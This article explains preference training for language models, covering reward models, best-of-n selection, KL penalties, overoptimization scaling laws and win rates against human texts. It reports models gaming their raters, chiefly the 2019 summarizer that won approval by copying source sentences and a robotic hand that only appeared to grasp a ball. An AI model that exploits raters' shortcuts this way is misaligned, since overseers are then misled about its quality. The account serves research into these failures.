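# Language models trained on human preferences whose outputs are rated above human-written texts

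## Demonstrations, comparisons and win rates

Preference training adjusts a language model so that people choose its outputs over the alternatives. Since 2019, developers have repeatedly used it to build models whose summaries, answers and other texts evaluators preferred to human-written texts for the same task. The meaning of such a result depends on how the training works and whose writing and opinions are used.

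A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by picking one token after another. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large collection of web pages and books. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any passage but often fails to do what a user wants. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which a large pretrained model received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Developers therefore train the model further, using outputs that people write for it to imitate or people's choices between existing outputs.

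### Demonstrations and comparisons

A demonstration is a human-written output used to train a model by imitation. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token the person wrote, given the text before it. The result is an imitation-trained model. This method is also called "supervised fine-tuning" or "behavior cloning".

Demonstrations can be written for the purpose, taken from existing text or recorded as actions. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that follows written instructions, contractors wrote replies to many kinds of requests, and the imitation data covered about 13,000 requests (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), also at OpenAI, used the short summaries, marked "TL;DR", that users of the discussion site Reddit had already attached to their own posts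 (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*). For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected around 6,000 examples of people answering questions with a text-based web browser, and the model learned to imitate their searches and clicks as well as their answers.

A comparison is a rater's choice of the better of two or more outputs for the same input. The rater writes nothing for the model to copy. In the Reddit project, labelers wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic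 had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn.

All of these records are relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown. The comparison still counts as data even if both answers are wrong.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Stiennon and colleagues set out a sequence that the WebGPT and InstructGPT teams later followed. The developers start with a model trained by imitation and draw samples from it. The model can pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same input can produce many different outputs. Raters then compare these samples with one another and, in the Reddit project, also with the posters' own summaries.

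The next step turns the raters' choices into a score. Developers take a copy of the imitation-trained model and replace its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. They train this reward model on the comparisons by making the following quantity, averaged over all of them, as small as possible:

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

Here x is the input, a is the output the rater preferred, b is the output the rater rejected, and r is the reward model's score for an output given that input. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output scores two points higher, σ is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred outputs and lowers those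 of rejected ones, most strongly when the rejected output scores much higher than the preferred one.

The formula is based on a model of choice that statisticians have used since 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain it as the assumption that every output has a hidden value, and that the probability of a rater choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between the two values. Minimizing the loss finds the scores under which the raters' recorded choices are most probable. Adding the same number to every score leaves the differences unchanged, so developers can choose where to put zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the Reddit users' summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' demonstrations. A positive score then means that the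 reward model rates an output above the average human text.

The last step changes the model that writes. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, receives a reward for it, and shifts its probabilities towards outputs that earn more. The Reddit and InstructGPT teams used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. The reward for an output y is

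R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model now in training gives to y, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original imitation-trained model gives to it, and β is a number the developers choose. The second term is a penalty for drift. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal. When the model has become ten times as likely as before to write y, the logarithm is 2.3, and with the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used in their main runs, the output loses about 0.12 of a point.

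The penalty stops the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. When outputs move further away, the score can keep rising while the quality that people see falls. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced this effect, called overoptimization, by weakening the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well, because reinforcement learning had made it somewhat worse at standard language tests.

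Best-of-n is a simpler way to use the same reward model. Developers generate n outputs and keep the one with the highest score; Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 and 64. The model needs no further training, but each answer takes n times as much computation to produce. Other methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization, which Liu and colleagues discuss. Developers can also repeat the cycle, gathering new comparisons on the improved model. Bai and colleagues did so roughly once a week for about five weeks.

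Preference training has since become one part of a longer process. In the September 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert lists it beside imitation and beside reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be verified. He holds that it mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and improves capability to a lesser extent.

### The win rate

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the model's output to the human-written reference text for the same input. At 50%, the raters have no preference overall. The win rate measures how often raters prefer the model's output, not how strongly, so a slight preference for it in every comparison gives a higher win rate than a strong preference in two out of three.

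Scores from a reward model translate into predicted win rates through the sigmoid. If Δ is the score of the model's output minus the score of the reference text, then

probability that the rater prefers the model's output = 1/(1 + e^−Δ)

A score difference of half a point gives a 62% probability of winning, one point gives 73%, and two points give 88%. A 60% probability corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 points. Bai and colleagues also express differences in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. One point of score equals about 174 Elo points, and a lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of the time.

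The conversion from score lead to win rate holds for a single pair of texts, and applying it to an average lead can give the wrong win rate. Suppose a model leads by three points on half its inputs and trails by one point on the other half. Its average lead of one point converts to 73%, but its win probabilities on the two halves are 95% and 27%, which average 61%. The converted figure is also only a prediction of how raters will choose. Bai and colleagues compared such predictions with their crowdworkers' choices and found them well calibrated for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, though they warn of failures once training pushes scores much higher. A claim that a model's outputs are rated above human texts needs win rates from people who read both.

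Studies handle ties differently. Nakano and colleagues count a tie as half a win in their evaluations. In training they give it a label of 50%, which pulls the two texts' scores together. Bai and colleagues kept ties out of their training data by discarding every comparison in which the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest available preference. Some interfaces prevent ties by using a scale with an even number of points. The choice can change the win rate. If raters prefer the model 50 times, prefer the human text 30 times and call 20 pairs equal, the win rate is 60% with ties as half wins, 62.5% with ties left out, and 50% if only outright wins count.

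### Who wrote, who trained, who evaluated

A win rate over human texts involves three roles, which summaries of the research often group together as "humans": writing the reference texts, making the comparisons that train the reward model, and comparing the finished model's outputs with the reference texts. The same people may fill several of these roles, or different people may fill each one.

| Test | Writer of the reference text | Raters who trained the model | Raters who evaluated it |
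|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Reddit users summarizing their own posts | Hired labelers | Hired labelers |
| Nakano and colleagues, against demonstrators | People using the same web browser | Raters with detailed instructions | Raters working under the same procedure |
| Nakano and colleagues, against Reddit | Reddit users whose answers got the most votes | Raters with detailed instructions | New contractors with minimal instructions |
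| Bai and colleagues, assistant replies | Hired professional writers | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers |

For InstructGPT, the same team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, ranked outputs for the reward model and carried out the main evaluations. To check whether the model had merely learned this team's tastes, Ouyang and colleagues also hired labelers who had produced none of the training data, and found that their preferences were similar. The main comparisons were between models and included no human-written text, so a high win rate in them is evidence that preference training improved the model, but little evidence of how the model compares with a person.

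A win rate against human-written text depends as much on who wrote the text as on who rated it. Labelers in the Reddit project judged a summary by how faithfully it would convey the post to someone who could read only the summary. The posters who wrote the human summaries had no such instruction, and their readers could see the whole post. The person who wanted the text is often neither its writer nor its rater. Ouyang and colleagues note that their labelers had to infer what a customer meant from the written request alone, and could get it wrong.

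### Writing and judging

These roles draw on two human abilities. The ability to write is how good an output a person can produce on the task. The ability to judge is how reliably the person can tell which of several outputs is better, or whether one is correct. Lambert says it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, and gives this as a core intuition for why preference data works so well. Liu and colleagues say, more cautiously, that in many cases comparing two candidates is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch.

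People who write well may still also judge well. Bai and colleagues conjectured that this was true of crowdworkers, and selected them by spot-checking their writing instead of their choices. They later found that the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. That does not refute the conjecture, because agreement doesn't show whether either person chose correctly. In the Reddit project, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of a set of comparisons.

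Some tasks are harder to judge than others. Anyone willing to read a post can check a summary of it, but without references, raters often need expertise to assess the accuracy of a long factual answer, even with a search engine. Nakano and colleagues therefore had their model quote passages from the web to support its answers. A win rate depends on the raters' judgement and cannot by itself show whether that judgement is good. Checking this requires a measure that doesn't depend on the raters' impression, such as an answer key or a program's tests.

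Does training a model to earn people's approval limit it to what those people could do themselves? This question comes from Paul Christiano's 2014 writing on approval-directed agents. Six years later, he led the team that trained the Reddit summarizer.

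## How a model trained on comparisons can pass the texts it imitated

A model trained by imitation or on preferences can write better than the people who supplied its data. Imitation can teach a model to avoid some of the errors in the texts it copies, and pretraining gives it knowledge that no single writer has. The model can therefore beat a typical demonstration without any preference data. Raters then pick the better of the model's own outputs, and the reward model combines the choices of many raters.

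### Averaging out individual slips

Developers control how a model samples its tokens mainly through a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token in proportion to its probability, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one. Suppose people writing a certain sentence choose the right word 60% of the time and otherwise make one of ten different mistakes, all equally common. A model that imitates them perfectly is wrong 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. Near 0 it is almost always right, because each mistake has a probability of only 4%.

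Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this effect on chess in *Transcendence*, since game results measure skill without human judges. They trained models to continue written records of Lichess games, with each model's data limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models never saw a board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels. At a temperature near 0, the models trained on games up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. The model trained on games up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

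A model that perfectly imitates several players and samples at a temperature of 1 gets the average of their results, so it cannot outperform the best of them. At a low temperature, it plays the move the group favours most, which amounts to a vote. This helps when the players blunder in different positions. For the model trained on games between players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, mostly through large gains in a few positions.

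Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 failed to improve on its data because a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who sometimes makes mistakes, in the way that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, though they could measure this only in positions that many games share. They also caution that a model's ability to remove errors isn't evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

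A vote can produce the right answer even when each voter is usually wrong, as long as their mistakes differ. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a set of facts about fictional people and places and simulated 100 experts. Each expert had the right version of about 20% of the facts and a random wrong version of the rest. A small language model trained on sentences from all of them answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose the most probable word, but its accuracy stayed close to 20% at a temperature of 1. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. If those 80 had shared one misconception, the model would have learned it. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often make the same mistakes about it.

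Imitation can therefore remove a typing error, a misremembered date or an overlooked instruction if different contractors make these mistakes on different occasions, but not a habit that most of the contractors share. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' scores on a reading test, where the answers are short phrases from Wikipedia. The idea of a vote fits long texts less well, because ten good summaries of the same post may have hardly a sentence in common. The chess result therefore probably overstates what imitation alone can do for summaries or essays.

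### Knowledge that no single writer has

A contractor writes from memory and whatever they have time to look up. A pretrained model has learned from text by a very large number of people, and Abreu and colleagues describe two ways this can help it outperform any one of them, besides averaging out their errors.

People write more about subjects they know. Most text on a point of contract law comes from people with some legal training, so a model that continues such text tends to answer as a lawyer would. Similarly, it tends to answer medical questions as a doctor would. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues derived the condition that, on average, the one who writes more about a subject must also be the better one on it. In a further simulation where each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model still became highly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about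 their own areas.

A model can also combine facts that different people know. One expert may know the town where a woman was born, and another may know which country the town is in. Neither can name the country of her birth, but a model that has learned both facts may be able to. Abreu and colleagues argue that this happens if learning the separate facts and a way of combining them is simpler than memorizing every combination.

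*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares two models trained on the same InstructGPT demonstrations, one with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 6 billion. The larger model scored higher before any preference training and gained less from that training. The scores came from a reward model rather than from people, but the result fits the idea that some of a large model's lead over its demonstrations comes from pretraining.

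### Choosing among a model's own outputs

Some of a model's outputs are better than its average, and a rater can pick them out without being able to write them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied this idea to simulated robots and Atari video games, aiming to teach tasks that people can recognize but not necessarily demonstrate. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one, usually in three to five seconds. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices with the same formula that later projects used for text.

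A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips in this way from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Nobody had shown the robot a backflip or written a formula that rewarded one. On some tasks with a known scoring rule, training on people's choices worked better than training on the rule. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people's choices can give the learner more useful guidance along the way. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), a different kind of reward model taught the same robot a double backflip from 300 human comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed because it couldn't count rotations.

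*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) started from poor demonstrations and a ranking of them. In its tests with simulated robots, the demonstrations were the worst attempts of a program at an early stage of learning to run. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of two short clips came from the higher-ranked attempt, then trained a new learner on the model's scores. The new learner often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration, both with the robots and in Atari games. Copying the attempts would have reproduced their faults, but the reward model learned from the ranking what made some attempts better and extended this to behavior better than anything in the data.

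The 2019 method compares the ranked attempts only with one another. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, point out that this loses information about how good the attempts are relative to everything else. Their method also treats good demonstrations as better than what the learner currently does, and failed ones as worse. With limited feedback, supplied by a program instead of people, it outperformed the standard procedure of learning from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards.

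These learners began far below skilled performance. A language model that has imitated good demonstrations begins much closer in quality to its reference texts, so picking the best of a few candidates can be enough to pass them.

### A worked example: the best of 16

Suppose a model already writes as well as the people whose texts it imitated, so its candidates and the human reference texts come from the same distribution. Each text has a quality q, with mean 0 and variance 1, and an appeal a, which pleases raters but is unrelated to quality. Appeal might come from a confident tone or a neat layout. Both q and a are normally distributed, and raters see only their sum, s = q + a. The model writes 16 candidates, the developers keep the one with the highest s, and raters compare it with one reference text.

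Each of the 17 texts, 16 from the model and one from a person, is equally likely to have the highest s. The person's text wins only if it has the highest s, which happens with probability 1/17. The model's measured win rate is therefore 16/17, or 94.1%, whatever the variance of a, and it would be the same if the raters judged only appeal.

The win rate on quality alone does depend on a. The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If a has variance 1, then s has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the kept candidate's score averages 2.50. Gao and colleagues give the rule that when a score is the sum of a true value and unrelated noise, the true value's share is its variance divided by the total variance. Here that share is half, so the kept candidate's quality averages 1.25.

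The kept candidate's quality varies around that average with a variance of about 0.65. Of this, 0.5 comes from the half of the variance in quality that the score leaves unexplained, and about 0.15 comes from differences in the highest score between batches of 16. The reference text's quality has a variance of 1, so the kept candidate's lead in quality has a variance of 1.65, or a standard deviation of 1.28. The lead averages 1.25, which is 0.97 standard deviations above zero. If it is normally distributed, it is above zero in about 83% of cases.

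If a has variance 4, the score averages 3.95, but only a fifth of that, 0.79, is quality. The lead in quality has a standard deviation of 1.36, so the win rate on quality is about 72%.

Appeal might also work against quality, for example if texts sounded more confident by leaving out necessary qualifications. If the variance of a stays at 4 but its correlation with q is −0.6, the covariance of a and q is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, and the variance of s is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6. The covariance of q with s is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so quality falls on average by 0.2/2.6, or about 0.08, for each extra point of score. The kept candidate's score averages 2.85 and its quality averages −0.22. With a standard deviation of 1.41 for the lead, the win rate on quality is about 44%.

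| Appeal a | Average score s of the kept text | Its average quality q | Win rate measured by raters | Win rate on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.77 | 94% | 94% |
| Variance 1, unrelated to quality | 2.50 | 1.25 | 94% | 83% |
| Variance 4, unrelated to quality | 3.95 | 0.79 | 94% | 72% |
| Variance 4, correlation −0.6 with quality | 2.85 | −0.22 | 94% | 44% |

In the last case, raters choose the model's text 94% of the time although it is usually worse than the human text. Developers would have done better to pick a candidate at random. With this much appeal, selection starts to lower quality once the correlation falls below −0.5. Gao and colleagues mention a real example of appeal without quality from the 2017 robotics work, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not.

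Real win rates differ from 94% for several reasons. The reward model that selects the output makes errors, which lowers the win rate. The model may also start out worse than the human writers, but selection can more than make up for this. If the human texts are on average one standard deviation better on the raters' scale, the best of 16 candidates still wins about 75% of the time.

### Pooling many raters

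A single rater is often wrong, but errors that differ between raters tend to cancel. If each rater independently picks the better of two texts 65% of the time, a majority of five is right 76% of the time and a majority of 15 about 89%. A reward model is rarely trained on 15 judgments of the same pair, but it pools judgments across different pairs by learning which features preferred texts tend to have.

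Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that a person's choice was random. Brown, Goo and colleagues found that their method still worked when the ranking of the demonstrations contained considerable noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyzed a simple form of pooling in which raters compare every pair of texts in a set once, and each text's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Even if individual choices are unreliable, the quality of the top-scoring text approaches that of the best one as the set grows. In their experiments, the same relationship between the amount of data and the gain in quality persisted when random errors reversed about a third of 300,000 choices, although the fit was slightly looser.

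Pooling raters' comparisons makes a reward model more consistent than the raters themselves, but the model keeps the preferences they share. The appeal in the worked example reflects one such preference. If most raters favor longer answers, the reward model learns that preference more exactly from more comparisons.

### How far selection can go

Best-of-n can only find outputs that the model already writes occasionally. One that turns up once in a million attempts is almost certainly missing from a set of 16. Researchers measure how far selection has moved a model from the original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. The penalty for drift in reinforcement learning uses the same logarithm.

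For best-of-n the divergence has an exact value. Rank all the outputs that the model could write by their reward-model score, and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The best of n candidates lands at position u with a density of n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 candidates must all lie below it. Selection has made an output at that position n·u^(n−1) times as probable as before. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1)·log u, and log u averages −1/n over the kept outputs, so

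KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The benefit also grows slowly. The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it, so taking about 60 times as many draws less than doubles the benefit.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens to quality as the distance grows. Human choices would have cost too much, so they let a reward model from the InstructGPT project, with 6 billion parameters, stand in for people. They called this the gold model and had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and used these to select or train a language model, while tracking the gold model's score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two curves:

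best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the smaller reward model's errors pull the score back down. Both depend on that model's size and on how many comparisons it learned from. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

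Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The penalty for drift had only the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also estimated that, under their assumptions, repeating the cycle for k rounds with fresh comparisons, as Anthropic did weekly, adds β·d·log k to the final score.

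In the worked example, appeal unrelated to quality slows the improvement but never reverses it, so the falling part of the curves must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

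One of their examples is the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 candidates, the small reward model scored a sponge highest, and the gold model also scored it well. Among 100, the top answer was a tornado, which the small reward model scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored negatively. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. A single question is noisy, but the pothole's score also shows that the gold model is an imperfect substitute for a person. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because their curves leave out any gap between people's choices and what they actually want.

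*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern when developers train directly on comparisons without a reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when quality is measured by the choices of the language model GPT-4. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, texts have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ, and the gain in quality from M comparisons within a KL divergence of K satisfies

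gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of texts that are relevant to a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, so the best a learner can do is choose among those it has information about. Moving the model further than about log(pM) adds no gain and risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a large reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model trained on its labels, the square root of log M accounted for 99% of the variation in the peak score, against 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M itself. Plain log M did almost as well, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. If the gain were proportional to the square root of log M, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about a quarter. The theory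 also leaves out generalization from the features of one text to another, which real reward models use to judge outputs they have never seen. The researchers leave tests with human choices and with actual training of the language model to future work.

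## The 2019 summarizer that won by copying sentences

In 2019, a team at OpenAI trained a summarizer whose outputs raters nearly always preferred to human-written summaries. The researchers were not pleased, because the model mostly copied sentences from the text it was summarizing, and they suspected that raters were rewarding the copying itself. This is an early real case of the problem in the worked example above, where outputs appeal to raters without being good.

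### Training without demonstrations

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained two summarizers from a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, one for Reddit posts and one for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The reference texts were the Reddit users' own "TL;DR" summaries and the highlights that the news sites published with their articles.

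The main 2019 models learned only from raters' choices, without first being trained to imitate the reference texts. The penalty for drift kept them close to plain GPT-2. For comparison, the team also trained one model by imitation alone and another by imitation followed by preference training.

Freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, read each post or article and picked the best of four summaries. Offering four at once makes better use of the time a rater spends reading. The reward model learned from these choices by minimizing

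loss = −log( e^r(x, b) / Σ e^r(x, yᵢ) )

where b is the summary the rater picked and the sum runs over all four. With only two summaries, this is the same as the formula for pairs. Each summarizer used 60,000 such choices.

The instructions called for a useful summary that stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. They required raters to mark down anything that did not appear in the source, but they did not mention copying.

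### A simple rule did as well

The team evaluated the models on 1,024 posts and 1,024 articles. For each one, three raters chose between two summaries, and the majority decided the winner.

| Comparison | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained model against the reference texts | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source against the reference texts | 97% | 89% |
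| Preference-trained model against the first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| Preference-trained model against the imitation-trained model | 97% | 80% |
| Preference-trained model against the model trained both ways | 80% | 74% |

Majority votes make a preference look stronger than it is among individual raters. If each rater independently picked the model's summary 88% of the time, a majority of three would pick it 96% of the time. An individual rate of 75% would be enough to produce the news figure of 84%.

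Ziegler and colleagues called the wins over the reference texts worrisome, and the second row of the table gives the clearest reason. Taking the first three sentences of a text requires no training and no understanding of the text, yet raters preferred the result to the human-written summaries 97% of the time, compared with 96% for the model's summaries. Raters also preferred the first three sentences to the model's summaries when they compared the two directly. The model's 96% win rate therefore gave no evidence that it could summarize better than a person.

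The model copied 71% of its sentences word for word from the source text on Reddit and 98% on news. The people who wrote the reference texts copied 1% on Reddit and 3% on news, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper.

One of the published samples is a long post by a musician about the singer Emma Blackery. His own summary was "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The model skipped the opening line, about where he had first meant to publish the text, and copied most of the second paragraph, leaving out a single word. The model's summary is readable and accurate, but it omits his jealousy of Blackery and that he can only bear a few of her songs at a time, which take up much of the rest of the post.

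The model's summaries began with the same three words as the source 28% of the time on Reddit and 78% on news. These rates fell to 0.2% for Reddit posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay", and to 1.4% for news articles that opened with a label and a colon. Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" for this reason. But plain GPT-2 also avoided these openings, so they cautioned that training on the raters' choices may have added only the copying.

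### Copied sentences are usually true

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the raters' choices. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied before it was trained on human preferences, and those summaries were accurate. Raters who followed their instructions would have picked them, and each choice pushed the model towards copying more.

The researchers read 30 summaries from each model on each kind of text and counted those that made only claims the source supported.

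| Model | Accurate on Reddit | Accurate on news | Sentences copied on Reddit | Sentences copied on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4% | 8% |
| Imitation-trained | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 3% | 16% |
| Imitation, then preference training | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 6% | 30% |
| Preference training only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 71% | 98% |

Thirty summaries is a small sample, but the gap on Reddit is too large to be luck. The imitation-trained model wrote fluent sentences of its own that swapped people's names or combined parts of different sentences into false statements, so choosing a copied passage over them is good judgment.

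Accuracy doesn't explain all of the raters' preference. If raters had always picked the accurate summary when only one of the two was accurate, and otherwise chosen at random, the counts above imply that the preference-trained model would have beaten the imitation-trained one 80% of the time on Reddit and 67% on news. The actual figures were 97% and 80%. Some of the difference may come from the majority vote, or from real strengths such as better coverage.

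The same calculation fits the reference texts much worse. The researchers found those texts accurate, and if all of them were, raters who cared only about accuracy would have preferred the model's summary slightly less than half the time. The actual raters preferred it 96% and 84% of the time.

### Copied sentences are quick to check

The other explanation is that raters were not really judging the summaries. A rater has to read the source and think about it to decide whether a paraphrase is faithful, but can spot a copied sentence at a glance, especially when it is at the top of the page. A freelancer who wants to get through many questions can save a lot of time by choosing whichever summary copies. OpenAI stated the rule as "if the summary copies, then select it."

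In the paper itself, Ziegler and colleagues are more tentative, writing that the model may be exploiting raters' simple heuristics. They report no measurements of how long raters took or how they reached their choices. They infer that raters took a shortcut because the first three sentences won and because the researchers thought the reference texts captured the overall message better.

Their figures on agreement give it some support. Two of the researchers answered a sample of the same four-way questions as the raters. On the Reddit summaries, the two agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. The main text gives their agreement with the raters as 46%, but an appendix table lists it as 38% and gives 46% as the rate at which raters agreed with each other.

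If the appendix is right, the raters agreed with each other more than with the researchers. Carelessness alone would normally produce the opposite pattern, because a careful person matches a careless one more often than two careless people match each other. The opposite pattern did appear on a separate task, where raters picked the happiest continuation of a passage of fiction. Researchers matched raters 44% of the time there, and raters matched each other 38% of the time. A shared habit among the raters would produce the reversal on Reddit, but the evidence for one is weak, since the uncertainty on the 38% is five points either way and the questions used outputs from plain GPT-2, which rarely copied whole sentences.

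The way the team collected its data made such a habit hard to catch. Raters made their choices while the model was training, and Scale had to return them within about 30 minutes. To find bad raters, Scale mixed in questions on which several trusted raters had already agreed. Those test questions used outputs from plain GPT-2. As the model in training copied more, its outputs looked less like the test questions, so passing the tests became a poorer guide to how a rater handled the real ones. The team often found drops in quality only after a training run had finished.

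### Some of the reference texts were poor

The raters may also have had good reasons to mark down the human summaries. Even a careful rater could reasonably prefer a copied paragraph to a seven-word joke. Raters saw only model summaries of 55 to 75 tokens, which always had room for detail. The team also cut every source to 500 tokens, apparently for raters as well as for the model, so a news highlight drawn from later in the article could have looked made up.

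In response to the 2019 result, Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their raters much more closely. When these raters scored summaries of the news articles from 1 to 7, they still rated the first three sentences of the articles above the reference texts, at 6.23 against 5.54. The copied sentences were about 50% longer, which helps a summary cover more. Adjusting for length narrowed the gap to 5.68 against 5.54.

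The researchers then checked the 20 of 143 articles for which raters had scored the copied sentences at least three points above the reference text. In 13 of them, the reference text left out a key point, often because the highlights were written for someone who had already seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable.

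This partly justifies the 2019 raters' preference for the copied sentences and weakens the view that the reference texts were accurate, but it explains only part of that preference. The reference texts won by a similar margin for 7 articles, and if the remaining 116 had split evenly, the copied sentences would have won about 55% of the time, compared with 89% in 2019.

The two projects' results differ more sharply on Reddit posts. In 2019, raters preferred a post's first three sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, while Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying did poorly with their raters. Better-trained raters probably account for some of the difference. The reference summaries had also changed, because the 2020 team kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which removed the shortest ones.

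### Evaluating with the raters who trained the model

Ziegler and colleagues warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of raters who trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned what those raters choose, but not that their choices match what the developers wanted. Training also rewards the model for exploiting any quirk in how the raters work.

Using new raters would remove only part of the danger. The first three sentences of an article won even though they had not been optimized to please Scale's raters. The raters preferred copied text before the model learned to satisfy that preference, so new freelancers with the same instructions and the same reasons to hurry would probably have shared it. A comparison with a rule known to be crude, along with the researchers' own reading of the summaries, exposed the problem.

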